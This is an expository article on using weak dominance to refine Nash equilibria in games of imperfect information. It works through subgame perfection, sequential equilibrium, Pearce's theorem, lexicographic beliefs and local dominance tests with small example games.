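# Weak dominance as a way to narrow down the Nash equilibria of games with hidden moves

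## Game trees, information sets and equilibria that rest on unreached choices

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do. Often the participants move one after another and some moves stay hidden. For example, a bidder does not see a rival's sealed offer, and a card player does not see the other hands. Theorists call these games of imperfect information. The usual prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own plan. Games with hidden moves tend to have many Nash equilibria, and some depend on a player planning a move they would regret making if the occasion arose.

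Since the 1960s, theorists have proposed stricter tests, called refinements, to rule out such equilibria. One of the simplest rules out any equilibrium in which a player uses a weakly dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

### Trees, strategies and tables

A game tree starts from a single point, the root, and branches at every decision. Each decision point belongs to one player or to chance, and the tree gives the probability of each branch at a chance point. Each endpoint lists a payoff for every player, and players care about their expected payoffs.

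Game trees represent hidden moves with information sets, which are groups of decision points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. The same moves must be available at every point in a group. Otherwise, as Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) observe in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, the player could tell the points apart by looking at the options. In a game of perfect information, such as chess, every information set contains just one point.

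Most of the theory also assumes perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they knew or did. In the game tree, all paths to a given information set of a player must pass through the same earlier information sets of that player, with the same choices at each.

A pure strategy specifies one move at each of a player's information sets. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 2*, calls it "a complete contingent plan". It is complete because it specifies a move even at excluded information sets, which the player's own strategy makes unreachable whatever the others do. Suppose a player first chooses Out or In and, after In, chooses U or D. Choosing Out excludes the second information set, but "Out, and U if I had gone In" and "Out, and D if I had gone In" are still different pure strategies, even though they lead to the same play against any opponents.

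Players can randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies, drawn once before play begins. A behaviour strategy is a separate lottery over moves at each information set. Take a mixed strategy that puts probability 1/2 on (Out, U), 1/4 on (In, U) and 1/4 on (In, D). The player goes In half the time and, having gone In, plays U half the time, so the behaviour strategy "In with probability 1/2, then U with probability 1/2" gives the same distribution of results. (The U in the first plan drops out of the calculation, since the player never carries it out.)

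Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that such a translation always exists under perfect recall. It may not exist without perfect recall, because a player who forgets the first move cannot correlate the second move with it by randomising separately at each move. A single lottery drawn before play can correlate the two.

The strategic form of a game, also called the normal form, is the table of payoffs for every combination of complete strategies. Theorists usually define Nash equilibrium on this table as a combination in which each player's strategy gives the highest expected payoff against the strategies of the others. John Nash showed that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Van Damme (2002) notes in *Strategic Equilibrium* that a player's mixed strategy can also be read as the probabilities that the others attach to that player's moves, rather than as deliberate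 randomising.

### One game solved in full

Hillas and Kohlberg use a small game that illustrates the difficulty. Player 1 chooses T, M or B. T ends the game with payoffs (2, 5), player 1's payoff first. After M or B, player 2 chooses L or R, knowing only that player 1 did not choose T. The payoffs are (5, 1) after M and L, (4, 1) after B and L, and (0, 0) whenever player 2 chooses R. Player 2's two decision points form a single information set, so each player's pure strategies are just their moves, and the strategic form is a 3-by-2 table.

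| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| M | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

We can find every Nash equilibrium by starting with player 2. Let *t* be the probability that player 1 plays T. Player 2 expects 5*t* + (1 − *t*) from L and 5*t* from R, so L is better by 1 − *t*, the probability that player 2 gets to move.

If *t* is below 1, player 2 must therefore play L for sure. Against L, player 1 gets 2 from T, 5 from M and 4 from B, so M is the only best reply. This gives one equilibrium, (M, L), with payoffs (5, 1).

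If *t* equals 1, L and R are equally good for player 2, so any probability *r* of R is a best reply. Player 1 gets 2 from T, 5(1 − *r*) from M and 4(1 − *r*) from B. T is at least as good as M when *r* is 3/5 or more, and at least as good as B when *r* is 1/2 or more. Both conditions hold when *r* is 3/5 or more, so player 1 choosing T is an equilibrium together with any *r* from 3/5 to 1.

No equilibrium lies in between. At *r* = 3/5 player 1 is indifferent between T and M, but if player 1 played M with positive probability, *t* would fall below 1 and player 2 would have to switch to L.

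The Nash set thus has two components (maximal connected pieces), an isolated point and a line segment. An outcome gives the probability that play ends at each endpoint. All the equilibria on the segment have the same outcome, in which the game ends after T with certainty, and they differ only in what player 2 would do if given the move.

### What is wrong with the segment

When player 2 chooses, player 1 has not played T, so player 2 can no longer get the payoff of 5. L now gives player 2 a payoff of 1 and R gives 0, whether player 1 played M or B, so player 2 picks L if they want the higher payoff. Player 1 can work this out beforehand, and should then play M to get 5 instead of 2.

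Player 2 would like player 1 to expect R, since player 2 gets 5 from T and only 1 from (M, L). But player 2 cannot make a binding commitment to R under the rules, so the plan to play R is a threat that player 2 has no reason to carry out.

A Nash equilibrium can include the threat because its strategies only have to be optimal when judged from the start of the game. Van Damme points out that such strategies are also optimal at every information set that play reaches with positive probability, but need not be optimal elsewhere. In the calculation above, the loss from planning R is 1 − *t*, which is zero when player 1 is sure to play T. Hillas and Kohlberg credit Reinhard Selten with the insight that irrational expectations about two players can make each of them look rational. Here, T is sensible for player 1 if player 2 would play R, and planning R does player 2 no harm if player 1 plays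 T.

Judging players at points they were not supposed to reach is open to a known objection, versions of which van Damme traces to Ken Binmore and Philip Reny. If player 2 expected T and sees something else, player 1 may not be rational, and player 2 may no longer have good grounds for predicting what player 1 will do next. This objection is serious in longer games but has very little force here. Player 1 has no further move after M or B, so player 2 does not need to predict anything, and L gives player 2 a higher payoff even if player 1 chose by accident. The argument against the segment depends only on player 1 expecting player 2 to prefer 1 to 0.

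### Why subgame perfection does not help

Selten's first remedy, in 1965, was to require equilibrium in parts of the tree as well as in the whole. A subgame consists of a single decision point and everything after it, provided it does not split any information set. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a strategy combination that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the full game.

Subgame perfection rules out the bad equilibria if one deletes M. Player 1 then chooses between T and B, and player 2, if called on to move, knows that player 1 chose B. The smaller game still has bad Nash equilibria, in which player 1 plays T and player 2 would play R with probability at least 1/2. But player 2's decision point is now the only one in its information set and begins a subgame. The only equilibrium of that subgame is L, so the only subgame perfect equilibrium is (B, L).

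With M back in the game, subgame perfection no longer rules out any Nash equilibria. The parts of the tree that start after M and after B each contain only one of player 2's two decision points, so each cuts the information set and neither is a subgame. The only subgame is the game itself, so every Nash equilibrium, including the entire segment, is trivially subgame perfect. This happens often. Wolitzky remarks that games with imperfect information have few proper subgames, meaning subgames smaller than the whole game, and sometimes none.

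It is odd that M makes this difference, because player 2 should make the same choice whether M or B occurred. The difference also depends on how one draws the tree. Suppose player 1 first decides between T and "not T", and after "not T" decides between M and B, with player 2 still unable to see which. The choices and payoffs are as before, but a proper subgame now begins after "not T". In that subgame, L is strictly better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, and the only equilibrium is M with L. Subgame perfection therefore eliminates the segment.

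Redrawing the tree does not always solve the problem, however. Hillas and Kohlberg suggest a version in which chance first decides whether M or B is the move worth 5 to player 1, and only player 1 learns the result. Player 2's information set then includes nodes from both results, so no subgame can begin after the chance move, even if player 1 decides in two steps.

In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) conceded that his 1965 definition left difficulties in unreached parts of the game. He called his earlier use of the word "perfect" premature and gave the old concept its present name, "subgame perfect". The paper's new concept gives every move a small chance of happening by accident, so play can reach every information set.

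### Beliefs and sequential equilibrium

In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) explicitly attached a belief to every information set. A belief assigns a probability to each decision point in the set, so that one can compute what each move is worth there even when the set does not begin a subgame.

If the players' strategies can lead to the information set, player 2's belief there comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Let *m* and *b* be the probabilities with which player 1 plays M and B. After learning that T did not happen, player 2 should assign M the probability *p* = *m*/(*m* + *b*). If *m* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, then *p* = 3/4. If player 1 plays T for certain, *m* and *b* are both zero, so the fraction is 0/0 and Bayes' rule gives no answer. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2026) describes the problem as having to condition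 on an event that should not have happened if the players had followed their strategies.

A sequential equilibrium is a pair made up of strategies and beliefs that meets two conditions:

- Sequential rationality: at every information set, reached or not, the player's strategy from there on gives the highest expected payoff, given the belief at that set and the other players' strategies.
- Consistency: there is a sequence of strategy combinations that give every move positive probability and approach the equilibrium strategies, and the beliefs that Bayes' rule yields along the sequence approach the equilibrium beliefs.

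The second condition covers the 0/0 case, but in this game it counts every belief of player 2 as consistent when player 1 plays T. Suppose player 1 intends T but plays M by mistake with probability *ε* and B with probability *ε*². Then *p* = 1/(1 + *ε*), which tends to 1 as *ε* tends to 0. If the two probabilities are swapped, *p* tends to 0. If they stay in a fixed ratio, *p* can take any value in between, depending on the ratio.

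Sequential rationality requires player 2 to play L with probability 1, because for any *p*, L gives an expected payoff of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 and R gives 0. Player 1's best reply to L is M, and Bayes' rule then sets *p* = 1. That belief is consistent because, if player 1 plays T and B with probability *ε* each and player 2 plays R with probability *ε*, then *p* = (1 − 2*ε*)/(1 − *ε*), which tends to 1 as *ε* tends to 0. So (M, L) with *p* = 1 is the only sequential equilibrium, which eliminates the segment.

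Removing the segment does not require the consistency condition. A weaker concept, which Wolitzky calls weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, keeps sequential rationality but constrains beliefs only where Bayes' rule applies, and it also removes the segment. For practical reasons, *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) adopts a version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium whose consistency requirement is more lenient than that of sequential equilibrium and easier to verify. The original definition of sequential equilibrium also requires a finite number of moves, but *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) extends it to some games in which a player chooses from a continuum.

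Beliefs matter much more if player 2 receives 2 instead of 0 after B and R. R is then worth 2(1 − *p*) to player 2 and L is still worth 1, so R is optimal whenever *p* is at most 1/2. Player 1 choosing T, player 2 planning R, and a belief of *p* = 0 form a sequential equilibrium. The definition allows this belief because consistency depends on the structure of the tree and not on payoffs. The belief still looks strained, since player 2 is certain that player 1 deviated to B, which never gives player 1 a higher payoff than M does.

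Milchtaich objects to this freedom. A strategy in a sequential equilibrium has to be optimal given the player's beliefs, but a belief at an unreached information set can be largely arbitrary, and it may be the only justification for a planned move. The original motivation for the consistency condition is also flawed. Kreps and Wilson had claimed that a player with consistent beliefs could always trace them to some alternative hypothesis about the strategies in use, but Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that this was false. Van Damme thinks this is a limited problem because the idea of players reassessing the game halfway through was never very natural.

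### Doing without stated beliefs

The original game with T, M and B doesn't seem to need any of this apparatus. L gives player 2 more than R at both points of the information set, so player 2 can see that R is worse without forming any belief. Milchtaich's own proposal goes some way in this direction, because it allows a move to be excluded only if another move at the same information set does at least as well under all beliefs consistent with the strategies, but it still has to specify which beliefs those are. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) drops beliefs from the definition and compares the payoffs of moves at an information set against every way the opponents might play that allows the game to get there.

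One could also ignore the tree and look for weakly dominated strategies in the payoff table, where R does as well as L against T and worse against M and B. Both approaches rule out R here. Can weak dominance, which doesn't require specifying beliefs, replace sequential equilibrium in other games too?

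## Weak dominance between complete strategies

Dominance between complete strategies is easiest to define on the strategic form. A player compares two of their own strategies against every combination of strategies that the opponents could choose:

- One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff against every combination.
- It weakly dominates the other if it gives at least as much against every combination and more against at least one.
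- It very weakly dominates the other if it gives at least as much against every combination, whether or not it ever gives more.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) note in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance* that two strategies can very weakly dominate each other. This is common in game trees. The plans (Out, U) and (Out, D) from the earlier example always have equal payoffs, so each very weakly dominates the other, but neither weakly dominates the other. Comparing these two plans by weak dominance therefore gives no reason to prefer U or D at the excluded information set.

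To test whether one strategy weakly dominates another, it is enough to compare their payoffs against the opponents' pure strategies. Cheng and Börgers (2023) explain in *Dominance and Optimality* that checking mixed strategies as well would not change the result, because the payoff against a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs against pure ones.

In the game with T, M and B, L weakly dominates R, so player 2 uses a weakly dominated strategy in every equilibrium on the segment where player 1 plays T. For player 1, M weakly dominates B, since it gives 5 instead of 4 against L and the same payoff against R. Neither T nor M dominates the other, because T gives a higher payoff against R and a lower one against L. The only undominated equilibrium is (M, L).

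### Undominated and dominant strategies

An even smaller game, from University of Edinburgh lecture slides, shows that every player in an equilibrium can be using a weakly dominated strategy. Two players each choose Go or Stay. Both get 1 if both choose Go, and otherwise both get 0.

| | Go | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stay | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the other player chooses Go with probability *q*, Go has an expected payoff of *q* and Stay has a payoff of 0. Go is the only best reply whenever *q* is above zero, so the only equilibria are (Go, Go) and (Stay, Stay). In (Stay, Stay), both players use a weakly dominated strategy.

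(Stay, Stay) is also a sequential equilibrium. If we draw the game as a tree in which player 2 moves second without seeing player 1's choice, play reaches both information sets. Player 2 correctly believes that player 1 chose Stay, and both of player 2's moves then give player 2 a payoff of 0. So weak dominance can remove sequential equilibria.

Go is also weakly dominant here, meaning that it does at least as well as every other strategy against anything the opponent does. (Slides from Columbia University use a narrower definition, under which a dominant strategy must also sometimes beat each of the others, so a strategy with an exact duplicate can't be dominant.) A player may have several undominated strategies that are each best in different circumstances, like T and M above. Every player in a finite game has at least one undominated strategy, but many have no dominant one. If a player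 has a dominant strategy, their only other undominated strategies are those that always give them the same payoff as the dominant one.

### Dominance by a mixture, and how to test for it

Sometimes a lottery over several strategies dominates a bad strategy even though no single strategy does. The following table, which gives only player 1's payoffs, adds column Z to an example from the Columbia slides.

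| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| V | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

U is worse than D against Y, and V is worse than D against X. But a player who tosses a fair coin between U and V expects 1.5 against X, 1.5 against Y and 1 against Z, so the coin toss weakly dominates D.

Conitzer and Sandholm give a general test in the form of a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. To test a strategy *s*, let *p*(*r*) be the weight that a candidate mixture puts on each pure strategy *r*, and let *u*(*r*, *c*) be the payoff of *r* against the opponents' combination *c*. Then choose the weights to

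- maximise the sum, over all *c*, of Σ *p*(*r*)*u*(*r*, *c*) − *u*(*s*, *c*),
- subject to Σ *p*(*r*)*u*(*r*, *c*) ≥ *u*(*s*, *c*) for every *c*,
- with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1.

The constraints keep only mixtures that never do worse than *s*, and the sum adds up their gains over *s*. If the maximum is above zero, the mixture gains somewhere, so it weakly dominates *s*. If the maximum is zero, *s* is undominated. (Putting all the weight on *s* itself always satisfies the constraints and gives zero.)

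To test D, let the weights be *u*, *v* and *d*. The gains over D are 3*u* + *d* − 1 against X, 3*v* + *d* − 1 against Y, and 0 against Z. Since the weights add up to 1, the total gain is 1 − *d*. This reaches its maximum of 1 at *d* = 0, where any *u* from 1/3 to 2/3 satisfies the constraints, so D is weakly dominated.

If D's payoff against both X and Y were *k* instead of 1, the total gain would be (1 − *d*)(3 − 2*k*). This can be positive only if *k* is below 1.5, so D is undominated if *k* is at least 1.5.

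Strict dominance needs a different program, because a linear program cannot contain a strict inequality. Conitzer and Sandholm add a constant to make all payoffs positive, drop the requirement that the weights add up to 1, and find the smallest total weight that gives at least the payoff of *s* against every opposing strategy. If that total is below 1, *s* is strictly dominated. In the original table, all three rows give the same payoff against Z, so the total cannot fall below 1 and D is not strictly dominated.

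Mixtures are unnecessary if every payoff is 0 or 1, because any mixture that weakly dominates a strategy *s* contains a strategy that weakly dominates *s* by itself. Every strategy in the mixture must yield 1 wherever *s* does, and at least one must also yield 1 somewhere that *s* yields 0.

A computer can solve these programs in time that grows polynomially with the size of the payoff table. But the table can be enormous if the game is a tree. A player with ten information sets and two moves at each has 1,024 pure strategies. In Bayesian games, players have private information, and a strategy assigns an action to each thing a player might know. Conitzer and Sandholm found that testing whether another pure strategy dominates a given one in these games is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known, yet testing whether a mixture does takes only one linear program of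 manageable size.

### Undominated strategies and full-support beliefs

Undominated strategies can also be described in terms of the player's beliefs. David Pearce proved in 1984 that a strategy in a finite game is undominated if and only if it is a best reply to some full-support belief. Such a belief gives positive probability to every combination of the opponents' pure strategies.

One half of the theorem follows by averaging. If a mixture weakly dominates *s*, its gain over *s* is never negative and is positive against at least one combination. A full-support belief gives that combination positive probability, so the expected gain is positive and *s* is not a best reply.

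For the other half, suppose *s* is not a best reply to any full-support belief. We then have to find a mixture that dominates it. Cheng and Börgers use an approach that they credit to Peter Fishburn:

1. For each full-support belief, list the expected advantage of every other pure strategy over *s*. If there are *n* other strategies, this list is a point in *n*-dimensional space.
2. The points for all full-support beliefs form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, because averaging two beliefs averages the advantages.
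3. No point in the set has all its coordinates at or below zero, since *s* would then be a best reply to that belief.
4. By a version of the separating hyperplane theorem, there are weights, none of them negative, for which the weighted sum of the advantages is at least zero at every point of the set and positive at one or more.
5. Scale the weights to add up to 1 and they become a mixed strategy. It does at least as well as *s* against every full-support belief, and by continuity against every pure combination too. It does better on average against some belief, so it must do better against some combination. It therefore weakly dominates *s*.

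In the table with U, V and D, let *a* and *b* be the probabilities of X and Y. U's expected payoff exceeds D's by 2*a* − *b*, and V's exceeds D's by 2*b* − *a*. The sum of these differences is *a* + *b*, which is positive under any full-support belief, so at least one of U and V is better than D. Weights of 1/2 and 1/2 in step 4 give the coin toss that dominated D before. If D's payoff against X and Y were 1.5 instead, all three strategies would have an expected payoff of 1.4 under the belief (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so D would be a best reply.

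By a similar theorem, a strategy is not strictly dominated exactly when it is a best reply to some belief, which need not have full support. A strategy that is weakly but not strictly dominated is therefore a best reply to some beliefs, but only to ones that assign probability zero to something the other players could do. In the original table, D is a best reply only if the player is certain of Z.

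The theorem also shows when an equilibrium survives the weak dominance test. In the variant of the T, M and B game where player 2 gets 2 after B and R, R is a best reply to any full-support belief that makes B at least as likely as M. R is therefore undominated, and the equilibrium in which player 1 plays T and player 2 plans R survives. Player 1 has reason to avoid B because M weakly dominates it, but a single round of the test still allows player 2 to believe that B is at least as likely as M.

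### Beliefs about several opponents

With two or more opponents, the belief in the theorem is a probability distribution over combinations of their strategies, and it may be correlated. Step 2 of the proof can fail if beliefs have to treat the opponents as independent, because the average of two independent beliefs is usually correlated.

An extension of an example by Hillas and Kohlberg shows the difference. Player 1 chooses T or B, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 bets on the result. Bet W pays 1 after (T, L), and bet E pays 1 after (B, R). The extension adds a hedge that pays 1/2 after either of those results and a safe option that always pays 3/8. If player 3 assigns probability 0.45 to each of (T, L) and (B, R) and 0.05 to each of the other two results, then W, E and the hedge each have an expected payoff of 0.45, while the safe option has 0.375. The hedge is therefore undominated,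 because it is a best reply to a full-support belief.

However, no independent belief makes the hedge a best reply. If T has probability *p* and L has probability *q*, W is worth *pq*, E is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and the hedge is worth the average of the two. The hedge is as good as the better bet only if W and E are worth the same, which requires *p* + *q* = 1. It is then worth *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4, so the safe option is better.

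Theorists disagree about whether such correlation is reasonable when the opponents choose separately. Douglas Bernheim argued that it has no basis in the game, since the players' only relevant information is the game itself. Hillas and Kohlberg reply that player 3 may be unsure how people in general play. If player 1's choice of B would suggest to player 3 that people tend to play safe, it would also make player 3 think player 2 is more likely to choose R, even though players 1 and 2 never communicated. Their reply seems right for a theory about what one player can reasonably believe, and the linear program tests whether a strategy is "undominated" when such correlated beliefs are allowed.

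### Why an undominated equilibrium always exists

Weak dominance never eliminates every equilibrium of a finite game. *Sequential equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes from KTH, the Swedish technical university, sketches a proof based on forced mistakes.

If every player must use each pure strategy with probability at least *ε*, where *ε* is small, the restricted game still has a Nash equilibrium. As *ε* shrinks towards zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges to a limit, because they all lie in a closed and bounded set.

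That limit is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because payoffs change continuously with the strategies. It is also undominated. If a player uses a pure strategy with positive probability in the limit, then for small enough *ε* the player uses it more often than the restricted game requires, so it is a best reply to the opponents' strategies in that game. The player's limit strategy is therefore a best reply to opponents who use every pure strategy with positive probability, and by the theorem no such best reply is weakly dominated.

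The proof has to cover the whole mixture because a mixture of undominated strategies can itself be dominated. If D yields 2 against X and Y in the table above, U and V are still undominated, but a fair coin toss between them yields 1.5, 1.5 and 1, which is dominated by D's 2, 2 and 1.

In the Go and Stay game, forced mistakes give Go an expected payoff of at least *ε*, while Stay gives 0. Both players therefore choose Go as often as they can, and their strategies approach (Go, Go) as *ε* goes to 0. Equilibria that are limits of this kind are Selten's perfect equilibria, applied to the strategic form. With two players, these are exactly the undominated equilibria. With three or more, some undominated equilibria may not be limits, because players' independent mistakes cannot produce the correlated beliefs that the theorem allows.

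### The argument for avoiding dominated strategies

The case for admissibility, the principle that players do not choose weakly dominated strategies, needs three premises:

1. A player assigns probabilities to the opponents' strategies and chooses a strategy with the highest expected payoff.
2. Those probabilities do not depend on which strategy the player chooses.
3. The player gives every combination of the opponents' strategies a positive probability.

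If one strategy weakly dominates another, the first two premises imply that the dominant strategy is worth at least as much. The third implies that it is worth strictly more, because the player gives some probability to a case where it does better. The player therefore never chooses the dominated strategy.

In *Common Reasoning About Admissibility* (1996), Bicchieri and Schulte build the argument from Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle and strict coherence, a condition that corresponds to premise 3. They acknowledge that a player who gives zero probability to the deciding case will be indifferent. For example, a player who is certain that the other will choose Stay expects 0 from either move, so it is hard to call Stay a mistake.

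Nash equilibrium makes this objection harder to dismiss. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each player's belief about the others is supposed to be correct, so it must give probability 1 to what they actually do, which Premise 3 rules out. For this reason, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, consider a simple ban on zero probabilities too restrictive.

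### Letting unlikely events break ties

Blume and colleagues give the player an ordered list of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. The player compares strategies by expected payoff under the first distribution, uses the second only to break ties, the third only to break any ties that remain, and so on. These beliefs are called lexicographic because the comparison works like alphabetical order in a dictionary.

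Their example is a die that could conceivably land on an edge or a corner. The first distribution gives each face probability 1/6, the second covers only the edges and the third only the corners. One bet pays *v* dollars if face 1 comes up, and another pays 1 dollar if face 2 or any edge does. If *v* is even slightly above 1, the first bet is better, even though the second also pays on the edges. If *v* is exactly 1, the bets tie on the faces, and the second is better because it also pays on the edges. No value of *v* makes the bettor indifferent, which violates a continuity axiom of standard expected utility theory.

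Lexicographic beliefs have full support if every possibility has positive probability under at least one distribution in the list. A player with such beliefs never chooses a weakly dominated strategy, because the dominating strategy does at least as well under every distribution and strictly better under the first one that gives positive probability to a case where it gains. In the Go and Stay game, suppose a player's first distribution gives Stay probability 1 and the second gives Go probability 1. The player's two moves have the same expected payoff under the first distribution, but Go has a higher one under the second, so the player chooses Go.

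The player can therefore be certain of the opponent's move, in the sense that the first distribution gives it probability 1, and still have a reason to avoid Stay. A companion paper by the same three economists, *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (1991), requires first distributions to match what the others actually do. In two-player games, adding full support gives exactly the undominated equilibria. The paper also connects the list to small mistakes. If the first distribution has weight 1 − *r* and the second has weight *r*, a sufficiently small *r* ranks any finite number of strategies in the same order as the list.

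The same paper explains why players in a sequential equilibrium can use weakly dominated strategies. These players turn to their secondary beliefs only after something contradicts their primary ones, whereas lexicographic players always use secondary beliefs to break ties. In (Stay, Stay) nothing unexpected happens, so players in a sequential equilibrium never use their secondary beliefs.

This answers the objection that admissibility is incompatible with certainty, but one could still ask why a player should treat every strategy as possible, even if only to break ties. *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) makes avoiding dominated strategies part of the definition of rationality. Hillas and Kohlberg also cite a derivation by Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg that starts from a small uncertainty about payoffs. A practical reason is that switching to the dominating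 strategy cannot lower the player's payoff, whatever the opponents do.

That reason applies to one player at a time. Suppose we change the payoffs so that each player gets 10 whenever the other chooses Stay:

| | Go | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Stay | 0, 10 | 10, 10 |

Go still weakly dominates Stay, since it gives 1 instead of 0 against Go, and both give 10 against Stay. The equilibria are again (Go, Go) and (Stay, Stay), and admissibility leaves only (Go, Go), where each player gets 1. Two people who trusted each other completely could both choose Stay and get 10 each. But if either thinks the other will choose Go with any positive probability *q*, Go has the higher expected payoff by *q*, and neither player can commit to Stay to remove the doubt.

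## Weak dominance at a single information set

Weak dominance between complete strategies can show that a strategy is bad without showing which of its moves is the mistake. Ganzfried points out that eliminating a dominated strategy can also leave every branch of the game tree in place, because other strategies still use each of its moves. Both are reasons to want a test that applies to a single move at a single information set.

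Theorists have defined weak dominance at a single information set in several ways. The payoff from a move in the middle of a game depends on what the opponents have done and will do, and on what the same player does later. The definitions differ mostly in how they treat the player's own later moves.

### Two games about relying on one's own later moves

*Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) uses two small games that clearly distinguish the definitions. In the first, which we can call the task game, player 1 either passes an easy task to player 2 or keeps it. Whoever has the task then chooses Right or Wrong. Both players get 1 after Right and 0 after Wrong. The table shows the payoff each player receives, with player 2's choices in the columns.

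| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pass (Right if kept) | 1 | 0 |
| Pass (Wrong if kept) | 1 | 0 |
| Keep, then Right | 1 | 1 |
| Keep, then Wrong | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 1 by keeping the task and choosing Right, so both players get 1 in every Nash equilibrium. The equilibria differ in who does the task. In some, player 1 keeps it and chooses Right, whatever player 2 planned to do. In others, player 1 passes it to player 2, who chooses Right, whatever player 1 would have chosen. If player 1 randomises between Pass and Keep, both players must plan to choose Right.

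Applying weak dominance to the strategic form leaves only one of these equilibria. "Keep, then Right" does as well as Pass if player 2 chooses Right and better if player 2 chooses Wrong, so it weakly dominates both plans that begin with Pass. For player 2, Right weakly dominates Wrong.

The second game, the delay game, has only one player, who can take a payoff of 1 now or wait. After waiting, the player chooses between Right, which pays 1, and Wrong, which pays 0. With no opponents, the payoff table has a single column. Both plans that start with Now pay 1, "Wait, then Right" pays 1, and "Wait, then Wrong" pays 0. Only the last plan is dominated, so dominance in the strategic form does not rule out waiting.

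### Comparing every endpoint with every other

The crudest local test, the endpoint test, compares moves only by the payoffs at the endpoints that can follow them. Move *b* weakly dominates move *a* at the same information set if every endpoint that can follow *b* gives the player at least as high a payoff as every endpoint that can follow *a*, and a strictly higher one for at least one pair. The strict version requires a strictly higher payoff for all pairs. Ganzfried calls moves that fail this test "strongly dominated".

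In the delay game, Now can lead only to 1, while Wait can lead to 1 or 0, so the endpoint test removes Wait. In the task game, both Pass and Keep can lead to 1 or 0, so the test removes neither.

The test is easy to apply, since it only compares the worst payoff after one move with the best payoff after another. But it misses many obvious mistakes. In one of Ganzfried's examples, chance tosses a coin that the player does not see. One move pays −100 or 100 depending on the coin, and the other pays −50 either way. The first move is worth 0 on average, yet the endpoint test does not remove the second, because the first move's worst payoff, −100, is less than −50. In poker, the test also does not rule out folding a pair of aces, the best starting hand, when the alternative is to bet everything. Folding always loses a small forced bet, but betting everything with aces sometimes loses the whole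 stack.

Opponents' moves cause the same difficulty. In the Go and Stay game with the payoffs of 10, Go gives a payoff of 1 or 10 and Stay gives 0 or 10. Go weakly dominates Stay, but Go's worst payoff is lower than Stay's best.

### Obvious dominance

In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) applies a similar comparison to complete strategies. Li calls an information set an earliest point of departure for two strategies of the same player if both strategies can reach it and they first choose different moves there. A strategy is obviously dominant if, for every alternative strategy and every such point, its worst possible payoff from there on is at least as high as the alternative's best possible payoff.

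Li wanted to explain why people find some auctions easier than others. Suppose an object is worth $10 to a bidder. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding $10 is weakly dominant. It is not obviously dominant, because a bid of $11 might win the object for $7, while a bid of $10 might win nothing. In an auction where the price rises until only one bidder remains, staying in until $10 is obviously dominant. At any lower price, a bidder who quits gets nothing, and one who stays in until $10 cannot lose money. Once the price is above $10, staying in cannot yield a gain.

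The definition fits a player who knows which results each plan could lead to, but not which results of different plans occur in the same case. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is weakly dominant in every game that would look the same to this player. Someone who knows only that Go leads to 1 or 10 and Stay to 0 or 10 cannot rule out that Go gives 1 when Stay would give 10. In Li's laboratory experiment with three pairs of mechanisms, subjects in each pair chose their dominant strategy significantly more often when it was obviously dominant, even after five rounds with feedback.

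Obvious dominance differs from the endpoint test in its treatment of the player's own later moves. Li holds them to the strategy under consideration, and only the opponents and chance can produce good or bad luck. This reverses the results in both of Blume and Meier's games:

- In the task game, "Keep, then Right" pays 1 for certain and Pass pays at most 1, so "Keep, then Right" is obviously dominant. The plans that begin with Pass are not, since they could bring 0.
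- In the delay game, "Wait, then Right" also pays 1 for certain. It is obviously dominant, and so are both plans that start with Now.

Li's inequality removes Pass and keeps "Wait, then Right" if we use it to compare two strategies at a time and also require the better one to sometimes give a strictly higher payoff.

### Changing one move and nothing else

Ganzfried's own definition compares expected payoffs instead of endpoints. Let *a* be a move at an information set *I* that play can reach, and let *p* be a lottery over the other moves there. The comparison starts with any combination of strategies that reaches *I* with positive probability and in which the player chooses *a* at *I*. It then replaces *a* with *p* at *I* and leaves all the player's other choices and all the opponents' strategies unchanged.

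- The move *a* is strictly dominated if a single *p* raises the player's expected payoff in every such combination.
- It is weakly dominated if a single *p* never lowers the payoff and if, for each of the player's own strategies that reaches *I* and chooses *a*, at least one opposing combination that reaches *I* makes the gain strict.

Strict dominance requires counting only play that reaches *I*. If opponents can end the game before *I*, the player's move at *I* makes no difference when they do, so no move there could be strictly better in every case.

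In the coin example, switching from the sure −50 to the gamble raises the expected payoff by 50, so the sure loss is strictly dominated. In the Go and Stay game with payoffs of 10, each player chooses only once, so Stay is weakly dominated at each player's information set, just as in the strategic form.

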